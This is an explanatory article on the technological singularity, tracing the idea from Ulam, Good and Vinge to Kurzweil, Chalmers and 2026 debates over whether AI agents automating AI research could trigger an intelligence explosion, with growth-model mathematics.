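# The technological singularity and the dispute over whether AI agents are an early step towards it

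## What "singularity" and "post-human intelligence" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive technological progress, making change too fast or too strange for present-day models to predict. In most versions, this intelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that helps build a better AI, which helps build a better one, and so on. Mathematicians put forward the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and for decades afterwards it was discussed mostly by futurists and science-fiction writers. It now appears in economics papers, company reports and the news because AI systems have begun to help build AI systems. People who follow that work closely disagree about whether it is the start of such a transition. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a good deal of it arises because "singularity", "intelligence explosion"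 and "recursive self-improvement" each have several meanings, and a claim that is true under one meaning can be false under another.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point past which human life could not go on in its familiar form. This is a single sentence of paraphrase in a long memoir, with no mechanism and no mention of intelligent machines. But both men knew "essential singularity" as a technical term for a point near which a mathematical function settles towards no value, not even infinity. If the phrase was meant in this technical sense, it fits a breakdown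 of the familiar pattern better than a curve shooting upwards.

In *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined engineers starting with a machine that had no more potential than a small lizard. For a much larger sum, they could probably build one with the potential of a human baby, and for slightly more, a baby Newton. They could then school this machine, explain to it how it was built and ask it for a better design. The version of the idea that lasted is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which argued that a machine far surpassing any human at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

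The modern usage comes from Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge was a mathematician and computer scientist who also wrote science fiction, and he had noticed that writers in his genre could no longer extrapolate very far before their stories ran into something they could not describe. He put this down to the approach of minds better than ours, and he saw four routes to them:

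- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks which, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Every route except biology depends largely on better computer hardware. Based on the hardware trend, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that "intelligence amplification", which builds on human minds that already work, should be easier than AI, which requires first finding out what a mind is and then constructing one. The projects he recommended included mixed teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments.

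Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he thought still concerned normal progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. He reasoned that animals can adapt only about as fast as natural selection works, whereas humans run "what if" simulations in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations even faster would surpass humans about as much as humans surpass animals.

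The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized a different view of the singularity. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defined it as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He attributed this change to an acceleration that he said runs through all of biological and technological evolution. He held that the pace of change doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Humans would merge with the technology by taking it into their bodies and brains, and the distinction between human and machine would disappear. According to MIT's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he still expects this, with molecule-sized robots connecting brains to the cloud in the 2030s and a full merger by 2045 that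 expands human intelligence a millionfold.

### Three senses and a mathematical one

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" for all of these ideas. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, separated its meanings into three schools, a division that is still useful. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the future will bring faster change than the recent past did. The strong claim adds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict with fair precision when future inventions will arrive.

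In the *event horizon* sense, the singularity is a limit to prediction, named after the boundary of a black hole, from behind which no light escapes. The core claim is that minds better than ours will make the future different in kind. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what such minds will do would require matching their intelligence, just as you would have to play chess at the level of the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move. Yudkowsky credits this sense to Vinge and regards it as the original one.

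The *intelligence explosion* is Good's idea. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In its strong form, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, the strong event horizon rules out forecasting to 2099 by extending today's hardware trend. The strong intelligence explosion also rules out the steady pace this forecast assumes, because smarter minds would do the research faster. Vinge's founding essay does not fit this division perfectly, since it contains both an "intellectual runaway" and a limit to prediction. Sandberg (2009) notes in *An overview of models of technological singularity*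 that even this essay mixes several meanings.

Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. Some have little to do with AI, such as the inflexion point at which technological growth begins to slow. He also distinguished local versions, in which a single entity or small group pulls ahead, from global ones, in which the whole economy changes, and fast versions from slow ones.

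The ninth meaning on his list is the mathematical one, a quantity that reaches infinity in finite time. Exponential growth does not do this, because something that doubles every year is still finite on any given date. To reach infinity by a fixed date, the doublings have to come faster and faster. If the first takes a year and each one after that takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

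Kurzweil thought this unlikely, though critics sometimes treat it as what believers in the singularity are committed to, and dismiss the whole idea as unphysical. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, he showed that quite simple equations for the growth of knowledge reach infinity at a finite date, then set them aside because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He said his data fitted a "double exponential", in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially but the total stays finite at every date. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working in the field expects one. Researchers who use such equations mostly mean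 that the curve may fit for a while, perhaps over a very large range of capability, before factors outside the model become dominant.

### Kinds of post-human intelligence

"Post-human intelligence" covers any intelligence well beyond that of today's humans, whatever it is made of. Four kinds come up repeatedly.

Post-human intelligence can mean **a single AI system** that far exceeds the best humans in almost all intellectual work. Good called this an ultraintelligent machine, and the usual word now is superintelligence. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of better quality. He doubted that speed could substitute for quality, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

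**A population of AI workers** need not include any member cleverer than a human expert. Its advantage lies in numbers, speed and ease of copying. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, where the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate divides the text OpenAI could generate in a day, about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), by the roughly half a million tokens a model produces on a task that would take a human researcher a day. It assumes systems that already match top researchers and cost no more to run than today's. The paper leaves open whether any number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, which is Vinge's question about the dog. Ord suggests "labour explosion" as a more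 accurate name for this kind of growth, because it multiplies the amount of work rather than the intelligence of the worker.

A **brain emulation** would be a working software copy of a particular human brain, made from a detailed scan. It would start out as human as the original and become post-human by running faster, running in many copies, or being modified. Sandberg groups emulations with AI in economic terms because either would make minds copyable, which would make extremely rapid growth likely.

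**Enhanced humans** are people made more capable through implants and interfaces or through biology. Kurzweil's merger belongs in this category. Progress in one category can also speed up progress in another. Chan and colleagues mention, as a more speculative possibility, that AI could accelerate the development of brain-computer interfaces that let humans think and coordinate much faster.

The current debate is narrower than what Vinge had in mind. Almost all of it concerns AI systems, and it focuses more on a population of AI workers than on a single superintelligent mind.

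### How sources in 2026 use the same words

Despite Yudkowsky's distinctions, researchers still define "intelligence explosion" differently. Chan and colleagues, writing for policymakers in September 2026, use the term when AI speeds up its own progress so much that years of advances fit into months or less. In the same month, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), a group made up largely of economists, reserved it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and called the milder case "self-sustaining acceleration". Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and gave them another definition, in which the process eventually stops needing humans.

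The meaning of "recursive self-improvement", roughly AI systems helping to build better AI systems, varies even more. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, uses the phrase for an AI system that can build its successor with full autonomy. Ord uses it for everything from humans doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it. Journalists use such terms even more loosely. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* described "the singularity" as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, and reported company leaders' claims that it had arrived.

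| Source | Term | What it means | Place of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Intelligence explosion | AI-driven acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less | Left open; the definition concerns speed |
| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026 | Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | Left open |
| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026 | Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems suffice to speed up AI progress with no growth in outside inputs | May take part, but their labour does not grow |
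| Field and colleagues, March 2026 | Intelligence explosion | AI builds better AI, faster each time, with exponential growth in capabilities | Unnecessary past a certain point |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | An AI system designs and develops its own successor | None in the design and development |
| Ord, August 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | AI contributes to building better AI, even if the gains soon fizzle out | Anything from almost all of the work to none |
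| Axios, August 2026 | Singularity | Machines begin to accelerate their own evolution | Still choose goals and check results |

At a company where AI writes nearly all the code, people choose the research goals, and progress runs at twice its old speed, recursive self-improvement would be under way in Ord's sense but not in Anthropic's. A reader of Axios could fairly say that the singularity had begun. Doubled speed would still fall short of what Chan and colleagues call an intelligence explosion. If progress ran at ten times the old rate, so that a year's progress took about five weeks, it would meet their definition even if people still chose every goal, but Cunningham and colleagues would still not call it an intelligence explosion.

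The compression sense is easier to apply to real events than the infinite one, since no measurement could show a capability reaching infinity. It is still imprecise, and Chan and colleagues concede that defining an explosion precisely enough to detect one is left to future work. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed used "singularity", "takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" more or less interchangeably, so a quotation from someone inside an AI company may not show which of these things the speaker believes in.

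### Agents, training and compute

Present-day AI systems are built on models, which are large sets of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers *train* a model by feeding it huge amounts of data, or by letting it attempt tasks and checking the results, and adjusting the weights until its outputs improve. Training is expensive and slow, and Chan and colleagues put the longest current runs at three months or more. *Running* the finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change the weights and costs far less per use, so a company can run many copies at once. A population of AI workers would be a large number of such copies.

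Both activities use *compute*, meaning computing hardware and time on it. So do experiments, in which researchers try out an idea before committing a full training run to it. A company has only so much compute at any moment, and whatever it uses for one of the three is not available for the others.

Cunningham and colleagues define *algorithmic efficiency* as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so efficiency doubles when better methods reach the same level with half the compute. Their example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training compute needed to match its skill at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about two and a half times a year. The measure is rough, partly because some methods help large models much more than small ones.

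Efficiency in running a model is separate from efficiency in training it. Running models more efficiently gives a company more AI workers from the same machines, while training them more efficiently lets it build a better worker with the compute it has. Either gain can feed back into research. Software improvements take effect faster than hardware improvements because a company can put an improved model to work almost at once, whereas new chips take years to design and manufacture. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three possibilities on this basis: AI-driven software improvements might be enough to accelerate progress by themselves, they might also need better chip technology, or they might need both better chip technology and faster chip production.

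An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results, with little human direction, whereas a chatbot answers and then waits. Anthropic describes this shift among its own staff. From 2023 they used chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied into their own files. From 2025 they had agents that wrote and edited whole files, and by mid-2026 the agents ran code themselves and handed hours of work on to other agents. Asked to make a training program faster, an agent will rewrite the code, run it, time it and try again until it meets the goal or gives up. Part of an AI researcher's job is much the same, which is why agents are at the centre of the dispute.

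### Coming before and being an early step

A change can signal a transition without helping to cause it, as a falling barometer signals a storm. Vinge listed changes that he expected people to notice as the singularity approached, such as the automation of increasingly high-level jobs and radical ideas becoming commonplace in about eighteen months instead of decades. He called these changes symptoms and distinguished them from the singularity's arrival, which he thought might surprise even the researchers who caused it.

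An *early step* is a development that helps cause the transition. Suppose an agent finds a cheaper way to train models. If its developer uses the method on the next model, and that model finds further savings, and so on until years of progress take months, the agent's discovery was an early step. A chatbot that helped people with their tax returns in the same year would count only if it also contributed to this process. It has no obvious role, but it could have contributed indirectly if its subscribers' fees helped pay for the chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this route in their models, with economic output financing more compute.

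Pointing to a feedback loop is not enough either. Chan and colleagues point out that better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. They argue that this time may be different because AI systems would take over more of the work of producing their successors from people. By the looser standard, almost any advance in computing would qualify, and Kurzweil did write in 2005 that "we are now in the early stages of this transition", based on trends in information technology generally.

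Nobody can apply the causal definition with certainty until the transition has happened or failed to happen. Vinge described how it might fail. If people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, hardware progress would level off, leaving some very powerful machines but no runaway progress. If AI research stalls in a similar way, the agents that now speed it up will not have been an early step towards a singularity, whatever they contributed.

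## The argument that machines could design ever better machines

The argument that machines could design ever better machines goes back to one short passage in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that outdoes people at all intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. Most later quotations leave out his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but the Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* includes it.

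Good's claim that the machine could design better machines follows from his definition, but his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow rests on several further assumptions. The machine must be able to improve on itself, not only on what people would have built, and it must actually do so. Each successor must then do the same, a step that Ord calls implicit in the passage. The improvements must also not shrink too quickly from one machine to the next.

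### Chalmers's stricter version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument with explicit premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can see what they have to deny. By "AI" he meant a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

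1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Within decades of that, AI will lead to AI+.
3. Within further decades, AI+ will lead to AI++.
4. It follows that AI++ is at most some centuries away.

Each line includes the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a simple lack of interest. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be trivially true if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or the machines might choose not to continue.

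He offered two arguments for expecting human-level AI. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people will probably learn to emulate such machines. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He measured intelligence purely by behaviour, which let him set aside whether such a system would be conscious.

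The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people get to AI. Some methods, such as biological reproduction and copying brains more and more accurately, produce human-level intelligence but offer no obvious way past it. Chalmers expected machine learning to allow further progress, because developers could improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer.

The move from AI+ to AI++ is Good's explosion. Chalmers started with the first AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator and treated the difference between them as one step. If a system that is one step more intelligent can always create a successor at least one step more intelligent again, enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. This requires his *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He rightly called it the "most crucial assumption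 in the argument", because someone could accept human-level AI and AI+, rule out every war and ban, and still expect progress to peter out if the thesis is false.

Chalmers did not need this assumption to hold for all systems or forever. If each generation is 10% better than the last and superintelligence means a hundredfold improvement, 49 generations are enough. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, observes that predictions of an explosion sometimes rely on ranking all minds along one scale. Chalmers had already offered a version of the argument without such a scale. It requires only an ability, such as programming, that helps its owner create systems with more of the same ability, and that is linked to other abilities people care about. This version adds an uncertainty, because programming skill might grow rapidly while skill at settling wars or curing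 diseases lags far behind. Chalmers accepted that how closely such abilities are linked is an open question.

Chalmers's article drew 26 responses in a journal symposium. In his 2012 answer, *The Singularity: A Reply*, he expressed "a mild disappointment" that nobody had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

### A plateau and a runaway from the same premises

Whether repeated self-design has a ceiling depends on how each gain in ability compares with the one before. Suppose a system scores 100 on some agreed scale of ability and designs a successor that scores 110, a gain of 10 points. If each later gain is 90% of the one before, the gains run 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 and so on. They add up to no more than 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100 points, so no system ever passes 200. If each gain is instead 110% of the one before, the gains run 10, 11, 12.1, 13.31 and so on, and their sum grows without limit.

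| Generation | Score if each gain is 90% of the last | Score if each gain is 110% of the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 119 | 121 |
| 5 | 141 | 161 |
| 10 | 165 | 259 |
| 20 | 188 | 673 |
| 50 | 199.5 | 11,739 |

In both columns, every machine designs a better one, forever, so Good's passage describes both equally well. The 110% column also illustrates the proportionality thesis, since each system in it is exactly 10% better than its designer. The two columns are hard to tell apart early on, because the difference between 119 and 121 in the second generation could easily fall within measurement error.

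### Returns and resistance

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated machine self-improvement as a question about investment. An AI system can use its mental work to get more or faster hardware, or to develop better algorithms, which then let it do more mental work. He asked what the returns on this "cognitive reinvestment" are and whether they last.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced by causing fissions. With *k* below 1, the reaction levels off. Fermi's reactor ran at a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. The 90% and 110% in the calculation above play the same role as *k*. The reactor also shows why the delay between rounds matters. A small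 fraction of its neutrons came out late, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring *k* to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky cautioned that uranium is not intelligent and that he was not arguing by analogy.

Yudkowsky then set out three positions and the evidence their supporters might offer. People who expect a "fizzle" can point out that many computing problems demand exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so millions of von Neumanns would achieve little more than one. A "combustion", with *k* slightly above 1, fits the steady exponential growth of the world economy, to which AI would be one more contributor. Yudkowsky himself expected an "explosion", and he appealed to human evolution, where large gains in ability did not require exponentially more selection. He added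 that humans have never been able to use their inventions to give themselves bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI could rewrite its own software without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. All three arguments are inferences from other processes and don't rest on measurements of AI research.

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, split the question in two in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives his formula:

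rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the amount of design effort put into improving the system, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort one more unit of intelligence requires. In the 90% case, recalcitrance rises faster than optimisation power, and in the 110% case it rises more slowly. If optimisation power grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom also considered a case in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that each improvement makes the next one easier. In that case, intelligence reaches infinity within months.

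To support falling recalcitrance, Bostrom asked readers to suppose that capability had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, about in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) plus better software. Thorstad disputes both the doubling of capability and the constant effort. Transistor counts grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent, and keeping up the doublings took roughly eighteen times as much research by the end. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* also finds the case for falling recalcitrance ambiguous, because the costs of many technologies fall as people make more of them. These criticisms leave Bostrom's formula intact but undermine his reason for choosing a value that makes it predict explosive growth.

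### Whether the gains can last

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a sound concept and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that rapid growth would continue for long enough. One of his examples is a 1960 model that extended the accelerating growth of world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection he cites levels off at about 11 billion in 2100.

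Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Researchers find the easiest ones first, and later ones take more work. He stresses that this difficulty lies in the research problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it. That seems right, but more research effort can make up for the difficulty. Chip progress continued despite falling research productivity because companies kept adding people and money. If better AI means more AI researchers, the process supplies its own extra labour, and the outcome depends on whether that labour grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad notes that many models favourable to an intelligence explosion already include diminishing research productivity.

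Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, made a related point. If the first improvement adds half the starting level and each later one is half the size of the last, a system can improve itself infinitely often without ever more than doubling its intelligence. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answered that diminishing gains can still add up without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on does. The mathematics is correct, but it gives little support to the idea of an intelligence explosion, because the total grows so slowly. If a system started with a score of 100 and gained 10, then 10/2, then 10/3, and so on, doubling its score would take 12,367 generations.

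Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole process speeds up at most tenfold, however fast the nine-tenths become. The same arithmetic applies to a research programme in which AI does everything instantly except wait for experiments. François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, had made the bottleneck argument in a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky responded in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligent agents look for ways around an obstacle, which is why the world economy did not stop growing in 1200 for lack of wheat. He guessed that making AI researchers think a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fiftyfold. Bottlenecks of this size rule out growth to infinity, but even a tenfold speed-up would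 count as an intelligence explosion in the milder, compression sense.

Thorstad is surely right that growth must eventually run into physical limits, but Ord points out that if those limits are many orders of magnitude above the starting point, growth could still be enormous before reaching them.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Each 400-point gain multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo means exponential growth in the odds.

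Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers's evidence is harder to answer. To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers observed that Alan Turing's design ability was only a fairly small step above the average person's, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Restating it in terms of design ability alone does not help, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything.

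The thesis had very little direct support in 2010. Thorstad goes further and considers the singularity hypothesis improbable, partly on the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Readers who share his low starting estimate will agree, but someone who starts with no firm view on whether each gain will be larger or smaller than the last can accept nearly all of his criticisms and remain undecided.

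### Intelligence and its surroundings

Chollet's essay rejected the idea that intelligence is a separate quantity that a machine could increase in itself. He argued that intelligence belongs to a larger system of body, upbringing, tools and culture, and that every known intelligence is specialised for its own circumstances. A newborn human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive a few days, and children who grow up outside human culture do not acquire language. Improving only the brain would therefore no more increase intelligence than speeding up only the conveyor belt would increase a factory's output. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs do not have proportionately exceptional power over the world, and that AI is built by civilisation, since no individual mind could build it.

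He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. As Yudkowsky explains in his reply, published by MIRI, this average includes every conceivable world, most of which contain no patterns to learn. In the actual world, some methods are much more general than others. For example, a rule that estimates a coin's bias from past tosses works for any bias and loses almost nothing if the coin is fair.

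On exceptional people, he answered that all humans have nearly the same kind of brain, so comparing them reveals little about what a differently built mind could do. Studying the cleverest chimpanzees would not have shown anyone that humans could reach the Moon. Human knowledge of Go also came from a whole civilisation, with its masters and records of old games. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself without human examples, surpassed that knowledge in three days.

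Go makes this reply look stronger than it is. The rules of the game are its entire environment, so a computer can generate as much experience as it needs, whereas a system learning to run a hospital cannot. Chollet's objection then depends on how much experience of the outside world each new generation needs and how slowly that experience arrives. Yudkowsky made the same distinction when he wrote that needing some experience is different from needing so much that progress slows down badly.

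The dispute is now roughly about how much a shortage of data would slow the recursive process. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that it might hold the process back. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the worry that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data limits would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Results in AI research generally come more slowly than in Go but faster than in a hospital. An agent can find out in minutes whether its code runs faster, but the effect of a new training method on a large model may take months to appear.

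Chollet also argued that feedback loops are common and tend to produce linear progress, and he considered science the closest parallel to a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky pointed to the exponential growth of the world economy, but he broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear, and blamed human bureaucracy. He gave little evidence for that explanation, and if the real cause is that discoveries get harder, AI scientists would face the same problem.

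### Skill at a task and skill at improving

In 2016 Walsh, a computer scientist, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but he gave six reasons to doubt that runaway improvement would follow. He thought one of the strongest was that people who predict a singularity confuse intelligence at a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had become far better at recognising speech, but this had not helped it improve its own algorithms. People had made all those improvements, with difficulty.

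Yampolskiy conceded that this was probably the strongest objection on Walsh's list. He answered that a system superior to humans in every domain would also be superior at AI research. That is true only by definition, and it does not show that large improvements remain to be found. Later events provide better evidence. Ord lists early cases in which AI contributed to the tools of its own field, including better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient method of multiplying matrices in 2022. He describes them as minor, but they are still exceptions to Walsh's picture, in which skill at a task stays separate from progress in AI.

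Walsh also asked why a runaway should start at human intelligence, given that Copernicus and Darwin had each taught people that they were less special than they thought. He objected that the argument is partly circular, because it assumes that humans are clever enough to build a machine that can begin the process, which is part of what it is meant to prove. Chalmers can accept the first point, since his chain could begin with a system that is below human level overall but good enough at designing AI. On the circularity, he claims only that there is a reasonable initial case for thinking humans can start the chain.

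Walsh's other objections are weaker. He reused Vinge's example of the dog, which would not learn chess merely by thinking faster, but Chalmers had already excluded speed from his measure of intelligence. Walsh is right that some problems are impossible for any computer to solve, but humans cannot solve them either, and a machine could far surpass people without solving them.

There may also be a ceiling on intelligence, and Walsh saw little reason to assume it lies far above us. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a more recent version of this argument from Chollet, who compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", where further work hardly matters once the ball is nearly round. Chalmers responded to worries of this kind that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of the maximum. Human brains are also constrained by the size of the birth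 canal and a power supply of about 20 watts, and these limits don't apply to data centres.

### Rates and dates

None of this establishes how fast machines would improve. Walsh noted that exponential growth on one scale of intelligence is linear on a logarithmic one, and Chalmers agreed that his argument fails on some scales, so a growth rate is meaningful only once a scale has been chosen. The table also counts in generations, so the speed depends on how long each one takes. At 10% a generation, doubling takes a little over seven generations. That is under two months if a generation takes a week, but if it takes a year, many companies grow faster. In a second post for CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, Felten remarked that a savings account paying 1% interest also grows exponentially, without any explosion of wealth.

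The argument does not imply a date for the singularity, so predictions rely on other evidence, often trends in hardware or estimates of when people will be able to emulate a brain. Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 in a 1996 essay that he later marked as obsolete. Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI, and said in 2010 that he would be surprised if it arrived within three decades. By 2013 Yudkowsky thought that people probably could not work out the date of an intelligence explosion in advance.

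The argument establishes that superintelligence follows if people build a system better than themselves at designing AI, if gains in that ability keep producing proportionate gains for enough generations, and if nothing stops the process. None of the objections discussed here shows that these conditions contradict one another or the laws of physics. It is therefore unsurprising that the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 agreed that recursive improvement is possible but disagreed about when it might happen. To advance the debate, Yudkowsky suggested that each side write down the curve of returns it believes in and the historical observations that would prove it wrong.

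## Growth models of self-improvement

A growth model replaces a list of gains per generation with an equation for the speed of progress. The simplest one in common use is

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is some measure of how capable or efficient AI systems are, dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p determines how strongly the current level of A affects that speed. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p. After A doubles, it has to rise twice as far to double again, so the next doubling takes less time than the last only if the speed more than doubled, which requires p above 1.

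| Growth exponent p | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Growth over time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as long | Straight line |
| 1/2 | 1.41 times as long | Like the square of time |
| 1 | The same | Exponential |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | Infinite at a finite date |
| 2 | Half as long | Infinite at a finite date |

For any p above 1, the doubling times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total, so A has a mathematical singularity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out when it arrives. If the unit of time is how long A would take to double at its starting speed, the singularity comes after 1 unit for p = 2, 10 units for p = 1.1 and 100 units for p = 1.01. It comes later as p falls towards 1, but disappears only when p reaches 1, where growth is exponential. After 10 units, A has grown about 22,000-fold with p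 = 1 and about 38,000-fold with p = 1.01. Noisy data could hardly distinguish these two curves, although the second becomes infinite at 100 units and the first never does.

### Where the exponent comes from

The equation gives no reason to expect one value of p over another. Economists usually derive p from a research equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is their productivity. Jones included two factors that slow progress. Lambda (λ), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. Beta (β), which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A halves every time A quadruples. In Jones's account, technology could keep growing exponentially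 only because the number of researchers was growing too.

AI could supply those researchers. Let A be the amount of research work that one unit of compute can do, and C the compute a company devotes to research. As Ord explains, the total AI labour is then L = CA, and putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, this reduces to the first equation with p = 1 + λ − β. The λ appears because more efficient AI allows more AI workers to run on the same machines. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is larger than β, meaning the extra workers more than make up for the extra difficulty.

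Many researchers state this condition in terms of the ratio λ/β, the returns to research effort, which Chan and colleagues write as r. Ord instead uses r for the exponent, called p here. λ/β and p always fall on the same side of 1, but their values can differ. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, λ/β is 1.2 and p is 1.1.

With those values, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, a thousandfold gain takes about seven and a half years, and the singularity comes after about fifteen years. If β is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, the thousandfold gain takes about fourteen years, and there is no singularity. These values are illustrative, but published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

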